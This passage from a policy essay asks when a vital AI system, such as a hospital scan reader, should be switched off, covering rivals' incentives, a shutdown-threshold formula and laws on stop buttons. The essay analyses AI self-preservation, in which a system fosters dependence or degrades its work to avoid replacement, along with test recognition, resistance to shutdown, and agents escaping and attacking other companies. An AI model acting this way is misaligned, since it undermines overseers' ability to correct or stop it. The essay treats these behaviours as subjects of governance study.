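| Staff or patients become attached to it | People enjoy helpful company | It encourages attachment more when it learns of a planned replacement |

Investigators could look for intent by changing what the system believes about its future. They might give many copies identical work, tell half that the hospital has renewed the contract, and tell the other half that a replacement arrives next month. If the copies expecting to stay documented 90 per cent of their changes and those expecting replacement documented 60 per cent, one plausible explanation would be that the system was trying to stay in service. A habit learned only from training on customer retention would be less likely to vary with what the copies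 were told. Another warning sign would be a system that did its work worse to make itself harder to replace, because a system that was only trying to be useful would have no reason to do that.

Even these results would be hard to interpret. A model that learned from human writing might imitate employees who guard their jobs, without any lasting aim of its own. It might also recognise the experiment and behave well until it ended. Asking the model to explain itself would not settle the matter. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) cautions that the reasons a model gives do not establish its underlying motivation. And a patient system might need only a few undocumented tasks in the right places to become indispensable, too few for any statistical test to detect.

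The hospital can measure its dependence on the AI without knowing whether the AI intended it. If its staff can't do a task from the AI's written instructions, they depend on the AI for that task.

### What researchers have tested

In tests, some AI models have acted to avoid being stopped, although Biyani and colleagues found that models failed to comply in only 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of cases, depending on the setting. Tests that begin with an order to stop cannot detect a system that has made such an order less likely. The KAIST and METR studies of people working without AI did not examine whether the AI had encouraged their reliance on it.

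No published study appears to have looked specifically for AI systems deliberately making people dependent on them. Researchers would probably have to follow a system through weeks or months of ordinary work, because a single helpful act looks the same whether or not it is part of a plan.

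## What does a company or country lose by switching off first?

If a supplier found signs that its AI was making itself indispensable, it would have to decide whether to switch the system off while its competitors kept theirs running. Its customers could go to those competitors, and some would never come back. Governments have similar worries about rival countries. These fears can keep a suspect system running even when everyone would be safer if all the rivals stopped together.

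### What a company loses

Suppose the hospital group's supplier sells its scan-reading system to 1,000 hospitals, each of which pays $1 million a year. Suspending the system for 30 days costs the supplier about $82 million in fees. If 200 of the hospitals move to a competitor and stay there, it loses a further $200 million a year. Switching costs normally discourage hospitals from leaving a supplier, but a shutdown forces them to switch, and the same costs then discourage them from returning.

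In September 2026, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI says it did so "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI was arguing for shared rules when it said this, so it had a reason to stress how much it lost. The pause affected work on future models, so it is a poor guide to what a company would lose by suspending a product that customers already use.

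Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that his company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz is less impressed, writing in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts the company and sometimes doesn't.

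A company that stops may also lose researchers who want to work on the most capable models, though it can lose staff by carrying on too. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher had resigned and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives.

### What a country loses

A state that slows its AI development alone risks falling behind its rivals, and Barnett expects economic and military pressure to push even a well-governed state towards more advanced AI. Investors in the United States also have a lot at stake, because roughly 40 per cent of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

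American companies and officials mostly fear losing their lead to China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects to slowing down for this reason. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he doubts that a small lead in AI models would turn into military domination. He thinks the usual argument neglects manufacturing, energy and alliances, which also matter.

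Fear of falling behind China is a much better argument against halting all AI development for years than against suspending one system for a month. A country that suspends one provider's model can still use models from other providers.

A shutdown in one country can also cut off users abroad, as the withdrawal of Fable 5 did in June 2026. A Danish hospital that relied on an American system could lose it without any say in the decision. If a shutdown cost $2 billion at home and $6 billion abroad, a government that counted only the harm to its own citizens would count a quarter of the total cost.

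This might make the shutdown easier to order, but other governments would remember it. Some might pay for their own AI systems so that nobody could cut them off again. A future worldwide stop would then need more countries to agree.

### Trust or enforcement?

A simple example shows why rivals might not switch off their AI systems even when they would all benefit. Two companies run similar systems, both of which may be misaligned. If both companies suspend them, each loses 2 from the disruption. If both continue, each loses 6, mostly from the risk of a disaster. If only one suspends, it loses 10, because its customers leave and the other company's system may still harm it.

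The best choice then depends on how much a company loses if it continues while its rival suspends. The table shows one company's losses when that figure is 3 and when it is 1.

| The company's choice | Loss if its rival suspends | Loss if its rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend | 2 | 10 |
| Continue (trust problem) | 3 | 6 |
| Continue (enforcement problem) | 1 | 6 |

When a company that continues alone loses 3, each company prefers to suspend if the other does. The problem is then trust, because suspending is the better choice only if a company is more than 80 per cent sure that its rival will suspend too. At exactly 80 per cent, a company loses 3.6 on average whether it suspends (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10) or continues (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 6).

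If a company that continues alone loses only 1, each company does better by continuing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore continue and lose 6 each, although they would have lost only 2 each if both had suspended. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, which is what Axios calls the AI companies' position. Trust doesn't solve it, because even a company certain that its rival would suspend would lose 1 less by continuing.

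Enforcement can solve this problem. A fine of 2 for continuing while the other company suspends would raise the continuing company's loss from 1 to 3, leaving only the trust problem. If inspectors caught half of the violators, the fine would have to be 4 for the same average effect. If every company that continued were sure to be fined more than 4, whatever the other did, suspending would always be the better choice.

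It is hard to tell whether AI companies keep going only because they don't trust each other to slow down. Some leaders say they would slow down if everyone else did, but a company that intended to carry on regardless would have good reason to say the same.

The hospital's preparations also affect its supplier's choice. A hospital that can manage for a month with its own radiologists can wait for its supplier to return instead of moving to a competitor. Suppose such preparations reduced a company's loss when it suspends alone from 10 to 7. In the trust problem, each company would then need to be only 50 per cent sure that its rival would also suspend, instead of 80 per cent. If the loss fell below 6, a company would suspend even if it knew that its rival would not.

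### Reasons to go first

A rival's similar system may have the same fault as the one switched off. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked other companies. Amodei (2026) later urged every leading AI company, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, to act as if the incident had been its own. Similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

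In the two-company example, evidence of a shared fault might raise the rival's loss for continuing alone from 1 to 3, so that it would prefer to stop too. A company that suspends its system so has a good reason to publish what it found. Something similar happened with the Boeing 737 MAX, which China grounded two days before the United States did. But the affected airlines were all flying the same kind of plane, whereas an AI company can tell itself that its model is different.

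Stopping first may also earn trust. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says many recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice, and that rivals took more interest in the practice after candidates told them this. He sometimes sees a similar effect among customers. But he is describing his own company, and his claim is about safety practices in general, not shutdowns specifically. A hospital might prefer a supplier that had promptly stopped a faulty system, or one that had never left it without a scan reader.

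A supplier that ignores a warning may have to pay for the harm that follows. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that companies should be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks liability can't keep AI safe by itself. One reason is that a company can't pay out more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to reduce the damage from a disaster that would bankrupt it anyway.

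Barnett and Scher suggest in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that the United States could halt AI development at home and use its lead to negotiate a wider agreement. Because the halt would be expensive, it would show other governments that the United States took the danger seriously. Barnett and Scher don't expect a halt in one country to last, since others would eventually catch up. Anthropic has expressed a similar doubt about companies. In a statement quoted by Downes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), a commentary on Amodei's essay, it said that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider discussion that is missing.

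### Stopping together

Barnett sees dependence on AI as a political obstacle to an agreement to restrain it. As AI spreads through the economy, the armed forces and daily life, the most visible downsides of restraint grow, although he thinks the risks of continuing would probably be greater. People may also support AI development because they hope for medical advances or enjoy an AI companion, while job losses may turn others against it. He considers dependence harder to reverse than the political influence of AI companies or states' refusal to accept inspections. He bases these claims on his own judgement rather than on measurements.

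His plan would restrict new training but not the use of safe existing models, so the hospital would keep its scan reader and lose only future improvements. Investors who had paid for data centres expecting further progress would bear much of the cost.

The plan offers much less if the dangerous model is already in service, because Barnett thinks that containing it might then be prohibitively difficult.

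He also argues that states will accept long restraint only if they can verify that their rivals are complying. Governments may refuse to let foreign inspectors into military data centres, though satellite images, electricity use and purchase records could reveal some of what they hide. He finds some encouragement in the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Verification would help with both problems in the two-company example by giving each company a reason to trust the other and showing whom to penalise.

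Barnett and Scher use the term *Off Switch* for the technology, laws and institutions that would allow a legitimate authority to halt dangerous AI worldwide, including systems already in use. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an eventual worldwide halt, but they argue that people who disagree should still want the ability to stop. Nobody has built an Off Switch, and much of their agenda consists of questions about how to do it:

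- Who should control it, and how can they prevent its use in a power grab?
- Could a misaligned AI use it to shut down other AI systems?
- What evidence should trigger it, and how should its designers weigh false alarms against missed dangers?
- What is the simplest useful version, and could it start in one country?
- Should every country pause at once, and how much time does a short pause need to buy?
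- If one method of shutting off a data centre fails, is there an independent backup?

A false alarm does more damage when hospitals and banks can't manage without AI. Barnett and Scher suggest that an Off Switch could have several levels, covering different activities for different lengths of time. A government could then respond to weak evidence with a short or narrow halt.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

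On 28 July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The employees wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of this automation, but did not call for a pause.

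Amodei's September essay went further, with a plan in three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that the evaluators can check whether the companies keep their safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on how fast AI may advance, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

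Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers used the time to make AI safer.

Sam Altman agreed that companies needed to pace themselves and promised that OpenAI would admit similar evaluators (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). The lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws also called on the companies to work together in a public letter (New York State Assembly, 2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should regulate itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the commercial race. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader most.

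In November, Amodei outlined legislation that would limit how fast AI systems can build their own successors. He still considered a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, but said that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He also praised the White House for moving to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help with the trust problem.

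On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text. As Constantin points out, the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The last two omissions matter most if the companies face an enforcement problem.

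The proposals differ in how they treat AI systems that people already use.

| Proposal | New development | Systems already in service |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July 2026 | Tools to control the pace of automated AI research | Outside its scope |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Limits on the rate of progress | Evaluators would help to assess finished models |
| OpenAI's proposal, November 2026 | Proof of safeguards before each new level | Mainly concerns future models |
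| Barnett's plan | No training above a set amount of computing power | Keep running unless catastrophically dangerous |
| Barnett and Scher's Off Switch | Worldwide halt | Halt if dangerous |

The companies' proposals would mostly avoid disrupting services that depend on AI, because slowing the next model takes nothing away from the hospital today. The proposals could also give the hospital more time to train radiologists before it relies on AI for anything else. But a limit on future models won't remove a suspect system that is already reading the hospital's scans. A supplier that suspended that system could still lose the hospital to a competitor, even one that had promised to develop its next model more slowly.

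## How strong must the evidence be before a vital AI is shut down?

Even a supplier with no competitors would have to decide how sure it must be that its system is dangerous before switching it off. The hospital group's auditor has found that errors are missing from the AI's weekly reports, which is suspicious but far from proof. If a shutdown had no bad consequences, a faint suspicion would be enough. The worse the consequences, the more probable the danger has to be, and a short formula gives the probability required.

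### The shutdown threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the system will do serious harm if it keeps running, *L* the loss if it does, and *C* the cost of shutting it down. Let *e* be the fraction of *L* that a shutdown would prevent, which may be well below 1 if some of the damage has already happened or copies of the system survive.

Leaving the system on costs *pL* on average. Shutting it down costs *C* for certain, plus an average of *p*(1 − *e*)*L* for the harm that happens anyway. Shutting down is therefore better when

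*C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L* < *pL*, which simplifies to *p* > *C*/(*eL*).

The right-hand side, *C*/(*eL*), is the *shutdown threshold*. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 trillion and a shutdown would avert half of that. The threshold would be 1 per cent if the shutdown cost $50 billion, 10 per cent if it cost $500 billion, and 20 per cent if it cost $1 trillion. If the shutdown cost more than the $5 trillion it could save, it would not be worth ordering even if disaster were certain.

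The threshold is only as reliable as the estimates used to set it. Rough estimates of what a day without AI would cost the American economy differ by a factor of about twenty, so the threshold would differ by the same factor.

Doctors reason in a similar way. *The threshold model revisited* describes a formula by Pauker and Kassirer for the probability of disease above which treating a patient is better than not treating. This threshold depends heavily on the disease and the treatment. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which doctors may treat on a fairly weak suspicion because it can kill quickly, whereas they want to be nearly certain before they start chemotherapy. Shutting down a vital AI system may be as harmful as chemotherapy, but ignoring a suspected problem with it may be as dangerous as ignoring malaria.

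### Why wider use need not raise the threshold

Wider use of an AI system increases both the losses from shutting it down and the harm it could do if left running. A scan reader used in 1,000 hospitals, for example, can harm far more patients than one used in a single hospital. Greater dependence on a system is therefore not enough reason to demand more evidence before stopping it. The table shows what might happen when use of a system grows tenfold.

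| Situation | *C* | *L* | *e* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the growth | $50 billion | $10 trillion | 0.5 | 1% |
| Cost and loss both grow tenfold | $500 billion | $100 trillion | 0.5 | 1% |
| Only the cost grows | $500 billion | $10 trillion | 0.5 | 10% |
| Both grow, and a shutdown averts less | $500 billion | $100 trillion | 0.25 | 2% |

The threshold rises most when wider use of an AI system increases the cost of shutting it down but not the danger it poses. This could happen if the system could cause its maximum harm from a single computer, so that extra customers added little to the danger. The threshold could also rise somewhat if hospitals all had to compete for the same temporary radiologists during a shutdown, because the cost would then grow faster than the number of users.

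In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a new technology that spreads through the economy and may turn out to be disastrous. The damage is proportional to the technology's capability and grows with the number of industries using it, some of which cannot go back to their old methods. Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that society should adopt such a technology gradually, to learn about the danger before too many industries are stuck. If the possible damage is large, society should usually adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly, because a more capable technology does more harm when it goes wrong. They assume that people learn about the danger equally fast however many industries use the technology, which may not be true of faults that appear only in widespread use.

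### How much an alarm should change the odds

Suppose that 1 per cent of systems like the hospital's are misaligned, and that a test flags 80 per cent of the misaligned ones but also 5 per cent of the sound ones. Of 10,000 systems, 100 are misaligned, and the test flags 80 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 sound ones. A flagged system therefore has an 80 in 575, or about 14 per cent, chance of being misaligned.

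If every misaligned system would do serious harm, a 14 per cent chance of misalignment is enough to justify a shutdown that costs $50 billion or $500 billion, since the thresholds are 1 and 10 per cent, but not one that costs $1 trillion. If only half of misaligned systems would do serious harm, *p* would be 7 per cent, which is too low to justify the $500 billion shutdown too.

A second test could strengthen the evidence. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, a system that failed both would have a 72 per cent chance of being misaligned. But a second test that relied on the same error reports as the first might add almost no information.

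The 80 per cent figure may also be too high. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, finds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If misaligned systems behaved well whenever they recognised a test, and the test therefore caught only 20 per cent of them, a flagged system would have a 4 per cent chance of being misaligned, and investigators would learn very little from a clean result.

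Most of the flagged systems in this example are sound, so a regulator that shut them all down would mostly be acting on false alarms. Roulston and Smith (2004) studied weather warnings with a formula that compares the cost of taking precautions with the loss they prevent. They found that it can be better to set the warning threshold higher than the formula suggests, because people stop complying after too many false alarms. Hospitals might similarly ignore a regulator's seventh order to shut down their AI if the first six had been unnecessary.

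### Waiting, suspending or shutting down

Besides shutting the system down for good or leaving it on, investigators can wait and learn more. Suppose the flagged system has a 14 per cent chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, a permanent shutdown costs $500 billion, and a one-week investigation would reveal for certain whether the system is dangerous. If users adapt as in the earlier example, where the daily loss halves each week, half of the $500 billion is lost in the first week.

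The next table shows the average total loss from each choice. In the right-hand column, the system spreads during the week it is left running, so shutting it down at the end of the week would avert only 10 per cent of the loss instead of 50 per cent.

| Choice | If a week's delay does no harm | If the system spreads while it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it on for good | $1,400 billion | $1,400 billion |
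| Shut it down for good now | $1,200 billion | $1,200 billion |
| Investigate while it runs | $770 billion | $1,330 billion |
| Suspend it and investigate | $985 billion | $985 billion |

If delay does no harm, investigating while the system runs is best, because there is an 86 per cent chance that no shutdown will be needed. But waiting is worse than an immediate shutdown if the system spreads in the meantime or the possible loss doubles during the week. Suspending the system never gives the smallest loss in the left-hand column, but it protects against the worst result of waiting.

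This makes a suspension attractive when nobody knows how fast the danger is growing. A suspension also needs less evidence than a permanent shutdown. In this example, the first day off costs about $36 billion. If waiting one more day would reduce the harm a shutdown could prevent by $1 trillion, a one-day suspension would be worthwhile at any probability above 3.6 per cent. A permanent shutdown would still require a probability above 10 per cent.

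The advantage disappears if investigators cannot tell a dangerous system from a safe one. The hospital would then have suffered $250 billion of disruption, in the example's scaled-up numbers, and still be as uncertain as before.

In medicine, *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes two thresholds for deciding when to test a patient. Below the lower one, the disease is too unlikely to be worth testing for, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat the patient without waiting for a test. Investigators who suspected an AI system of copying itself might already be above the upper threshold.

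Partial measures can cost even less. If cutting a system off from the internet cost $50 billion and averted 30 per cent of the loss, the threshold for doing so would be 1.7 per cent. An even milder measure is to stop the system's use from growing. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by expanding a technology from learning by letting time pass. It recommends a cap on how fast a technology can expand, which regulators adjust as they learn more. Limiting expansion now keeps open the option of stopping later, because there will be less to undo. The paper's model assumes that nobody can reverse an expansion, so it applies better to the hospital's plan to extend its AI to new wards than to removing the AI from wards that already use it.

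A freeze on expansion leaves the existing danger in place. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of developing a stronger model from the danger of keeping a model in use, which accumulates each month. If a model in use had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each month, the chance over a year would be about 11 per cent, even if its developer trained no new models.

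In 2026 OpenAI suspended an internal model that had bypassed restrictions during long tasks. The company tested the model on the failures it had seen, added a monitor that could interrupt the model's work, and then restored limited access, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The suspension was a fairly easy decision because only a limited group inside the company was using the model.

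### What the formula leaves out

The formula needs a value for *p*, and often nobody has a good one. If experts disagree about whether 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent of such systems are misaligned, the same alarm implies either a 1.6 per cent or a 64 per cent probability that this one is. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) argues that evidence is still available in such cases, but of a different type. Investigators who can't measure the system itself can study similar systems, look at how often comparable events have happened, or rely on theory. Each of these adds steps to the argument that opponents of a shutdown can dispute.

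Irreversible losses are also hard to fit into the formula. If *L* is human extinction, any dollar figure is arbitrary, and a large enough figure would justify shutting down almost any system on almost no evidence. For smaller disasters, the formula may require too much evidence before a shutdown. It treats a 1 per cent chance of losing $10 trillion as no worse than a certain loss of $100 billion, but people buy insurance because they would rather accept a small, certain loss than risk ruin.

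A shutdown can also kill people. Suppose that late diagnoses and treatment during a shutdown would cause 2,000 deaths, that the disaster would kill 100,000 people, and that a shutdown would save half of them. If only lives count, the threshold is 2,000 divided by 50,000, or 4 per cent. The threshold in money might be 10 per cent. At a probability of 7 per cent, a shutdown would on average save lives but lose money, and officials can't use the formula to decide which matters more. They would also know that a shutdown would cause deaths, whereas the disaster might never happen.

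The losses also fall on different people. Suppose a shutdown that cost society $50 billion would cost the supplier $10 billion, and that the supplier could lose at most its own value of $100 billion in a disaster. Its threshold would be 20 per cent, while society's was 1 per cent. A supplier acting entirely in its own interest would keep the system on at any probability of disaster between 1 and 20 per cent. Similarly, Acemoglu and Lensman find that companies adopt a risky technology too quickly when they bear only part of the harm.

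### The precautionary principle

When the probabilities are this uncertain, some people prefer a rule that doesn't need them, such as the *precautionary principle*, which holds that we should guard against serious harm without waiting for conclusive scientific evidence. Applied strictly to the hospital's AI, it would require the supplier to prove the system safe, rather than the auditor to prove it dangerous.

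Critics call the precautionary principle vague because it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough or how great a burden a precaution may impose. They also argue that it contradicts itself, since a strict version would forbid both leaving the scan reader on and switching it off, which could also harm patients. The philosopher Max More proposed an opposing *proactionary principle*, under which regulators should count the burdens of their restrictions and the benefits people would miss, and keep their measures in proportion to the danger. In practice, this comes close to using the threshold formula.

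*Prudent avoidance* is a compromise that Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University proposed in 1989, when people worried about electromagnetic fields from power lines. Under this approach, when nobody knows the size of a risk, people should take reasonably cheap precautions and skip expensive ones. For a suspect AI system, the cheap precautions might include a short suspension or a freeze on new uses.

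After its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI adopted a precautionary rule for its internal work. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The precautionary principle seems most useful as a rule about what to do while people investigate. It is a much weaker reason to keep a vital system off for years, because the harm to the people who need the system keeps growing.

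### Why people put off the decision

People may delay a shutdown even when *p* is clearly above the threshold. The software engineer Steve Newman explains why in *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, an essay written soon after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. The people who control the off switch usually work with the system every day and know all the reasons to leave it on, while the reason to stop it is new and easy to doubt. As with closing coal mines, the losses would fall heavily on particular people, while everyone would share the benefit, a lower chance of some unknown disaster.

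Newman's main historical example is the space shuttle Challenger. In January 1986, NASA's leaders launched it despite explicit warnings about the cold weather, and everyone on board died. If they had postponed the launch, there would have been no explosion to prove them right, and people might have criticised them for an unnecessary delay.

Delay can also happen in small steps, each of which seems sensible. In 2022, NASA left its Artemis I rocket on the launch pad as a storm approached, because moving it indoors would have set back the schedule. Managers kept finding reasons for hope in the forecasts until it was too late to move the rocket. Newman expects decisions about AI to be delayed in the same way, with people asking for one more analysis until a crisis forces a snap judgement.

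Newman's other main example is the OpenAI board, which dismissed Altman and then took him back within days under pressure from staff and investors. Senior employees had been about to receive multimillion-dollar payments from a share sale that depended on his staying. In Newman's account, which rests partly on rumour, the directors hesitated for a long time and then rushed because they feared that one of them, Ilya Sutskever, would change his mind. Sutskever's later testimony supports the claim that they hesitated. He said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*.

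A reader of Newman's essay replied that the case teaches the opposite lesson. The board succeeded in dismissing Altman, and at first many people assumed it had a good reason. They turned against it only when no reason appeared. On this view, switching off an AI would also work, provided the people who did it could explain why.

The reply is partly right. The board did give a reason, that Altman had not been "consistently candid", but it was too vague for outsiders to judge. The board had material it could have drawn on, since Sutskever had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). One former director, Helen Toner, described specific complaints in public only six months later, long after Altman had returned to his job (Fortune, 2024). Still, a clear explanation might not have been enough, since it would not have replaced the money employees expected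 to lose. Dismissing an executive is also quite different from stopping a service, because ChatGPT kept working throughout.

### Deciding before the crisis

Newman's remedies include giving the decision to an independent authority, setting the criteria in advance and rehearsing the shutdown. He compares the authority to the range safety officer at a rocket launch, who has no stake in the mission's success and can destroy a rocket that goes off course. He thinks a government body would probably be best. A bill before the US Congress would let the homeland security secretary order some shutdowns, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026).

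Companies can also give the power to people other than their managers. In 2024, OpenAI removed Altman from its safety committee and gave the committee authority to delay launches (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). A critic quoted by O'Brien (2025) thought OpenAI's safety commitments could matter a great deal if board members took them seriously, or could "just be the words on paper".

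Criteria fixed in advance make it harder to keep asking for more evidence, but only if people can tell when a system has met them. One of OpenAI's danger thresholds refers to a model that can find previously unknown software flaws "of all severity levels". After the July incident, an expert told Fortune (2026) that it was unclear whether the flaws OpenAI's agents had exploited were severe enough to count. A limit on the probability of catastrophe, such as the 1 per cent a month that Gan discusses, is also hard to apply because nobody can observe that probability directly. The hospital could use something its auditor can count, for example by suspending the AI whenever three serious errors in a month were missing from the reports and nobody could explain the gaps within a day.

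Staff also have to pass warnings to someone with the power to act on them. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents gaining forbidden internet access, but the leaders handling a related security incident in July did not understand how serious this was.

Rehearsing a shutdown can reveal practical mistakes before a real one. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because users had taught it to post offensive messages, then accidentally put it back online a week later during testing. A rehearsal might also show which copies of a system the engineers forget to switch off and which hospital wards struggle most without it.

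Rehearsing a shutdown can lower the threshold by making the shutdown cheaper and faster. When stopping the flagged system cost $1 trillion, the 14 per cent probability implied by the alarm fell short of the 20 per cent threshold. If rehearsals cut the cost to $800 billion and let engineers act soon enough to avert 80 per cent of the loss instead of half, the threshold would fall to 10 per cent, and the same alarm would justify a shutdown.

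## Can the law demand both uninterrupted service and the ability to stop?

Rehearsing a shutdown achieves little if the law forbids the actual shutdown or gives nobody the power to order it. Hospitals, power companies and other essential services are legally required to keep operating, while some newer laws require people to be able to stop the AI those services use. An organisation can meet both demands if it has a way to provide the service without the AI, but hardly any laws require one.

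### Duties to keep going

Europe's main continuity duties come from two EU directives of 2022. NIS2, which covers cybersecurity, requires organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health to protect their computer systems and prepare backups, disaster recovery and crisis management. They must give a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours. For the most important organisations, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers other dangers, such as floods and sabotage. Organisations that a government designates as critical must assess their risks and prepare to resist disruption or recover from it, for example by arranging alternative suppliers.

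Neither directive specifically requires an organisation to be able to work without AI. Perez finds the same gap in American rules for hospitals, electricity grids and banks. Federal health-privacy rules, for example, make hospitals plan for an "emergency mode" that keeps patients' electronic records secure when computers fail, but do not require them to be able to deliver care without AI. A hospital could therefore be well prepared to restart its AI after a power cut but have no plan for a month in which the AI must stay off.

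### Stop buttons and safe states

Perez also surveyed 40 laws, technical standards and company policies on AI, and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. These are the EU AI Act, two Chinese regulations, two Korean laws, Vietnam's AI law and a Californian law on labelling AI-generated content. The other 33 include the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which commit the companies to delay or withhold new models in some circumstances but do not provide for halting a model already in use.

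Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to ensure that a human overseer can interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it "in a safe state". High-risk systems include many medical devices and the safety components of electricity and water supplies. An organisation that uses such a system must also suspend it if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of them until as late as December 2027.

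The Act doesn't define a safe state. For the imaginary hospital's scan reader, it might mean finishing the current scan and passing the rest to radiologists. A safe state is harder to define for an AI agent, because other systems may keep carrying out instructions the agent sent before it stopped. The Act also leaves open who may order a restart and on what evidence. It mentions backup plans only as something a robust system may include.

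A 2020 Korean law lets the head of any central government agency ask a developer, provider or user of AI to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Whoever receives the request must comply unless they have "good cause" to refuse. A hospital whose patients would die without the system would seem to have good cause. Perez doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the whole government and no organisation supports it. The science minister can only recommend that developers prepare for such a shutdown, so an agency might demand a shutdown that the system cannot perform. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, mentions emergency shutdown only in a clause about funding research into how to do it.

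Vietnam's law makes some allowance for dependence. AI systems that were already running when it took effect in March 2026 have 12 months to comply, or 18 months in health care, education and finance. During that time, the authorities can still ask for a system to be suspended if they think it could cause serious harm.

### What Montana removed

Montana came close to requiring both continuous service and a way to switch AI off. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) mainly limits the state's power to restrict private computing, but the original bill also had a section on AI that controls critical infrastructure. Anyone using such a system would have had to be able to disable it and return to human control within a reasonable time, and to carry out an annual test of a plan for running the facility without it.

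Montana legislators deleted both requirements before passing the law. The final text, *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (Montana Code Annotated, 2025), requires only a reasonable risk management policy, and a plan prepared under federal rules is enough. Operators have to develop this policy "after deploying the system", when they may already have laid off the people who could run the facility without the system.

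### A British power to close data centres

In Britain, the conflict arises in a single bill. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make certain data centres essential services, with new duties to protect their systems and report serious incidents, according to Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres*. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed giving ministers the power to shut such data centres down. His clause, set out in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), covers whole data centres and the AI systems they run.

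A minister could use the power after finding reasonable grounds to believe that AI had helped to compromise an important computer network and that this posed a catastrophic risk. Data centres would have to hold regular emergency exercises, and any that were shut down would have to take steps to prevent a recurrence before reopening. The High Court could order compensation if an operator challenged the government's enforcement.

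The clause counts large-scale disruption of essential services as a catastrophic risk, but closing a data centre could cause that disruption. The clause doesn't expressly require the minister to compare the danger of closing the data centre with the danger of leaving it running, or require the data centre's customers to have a fallback.

Sobel's clause was among those before MPs when they debated the bill on 16 June 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Backbenchers' amendments seldom pass without government support. The House of Lords was still considering changes to the bill in late August, as UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows, so ministers did not yet have the power.

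### The AI Kill Switch Act

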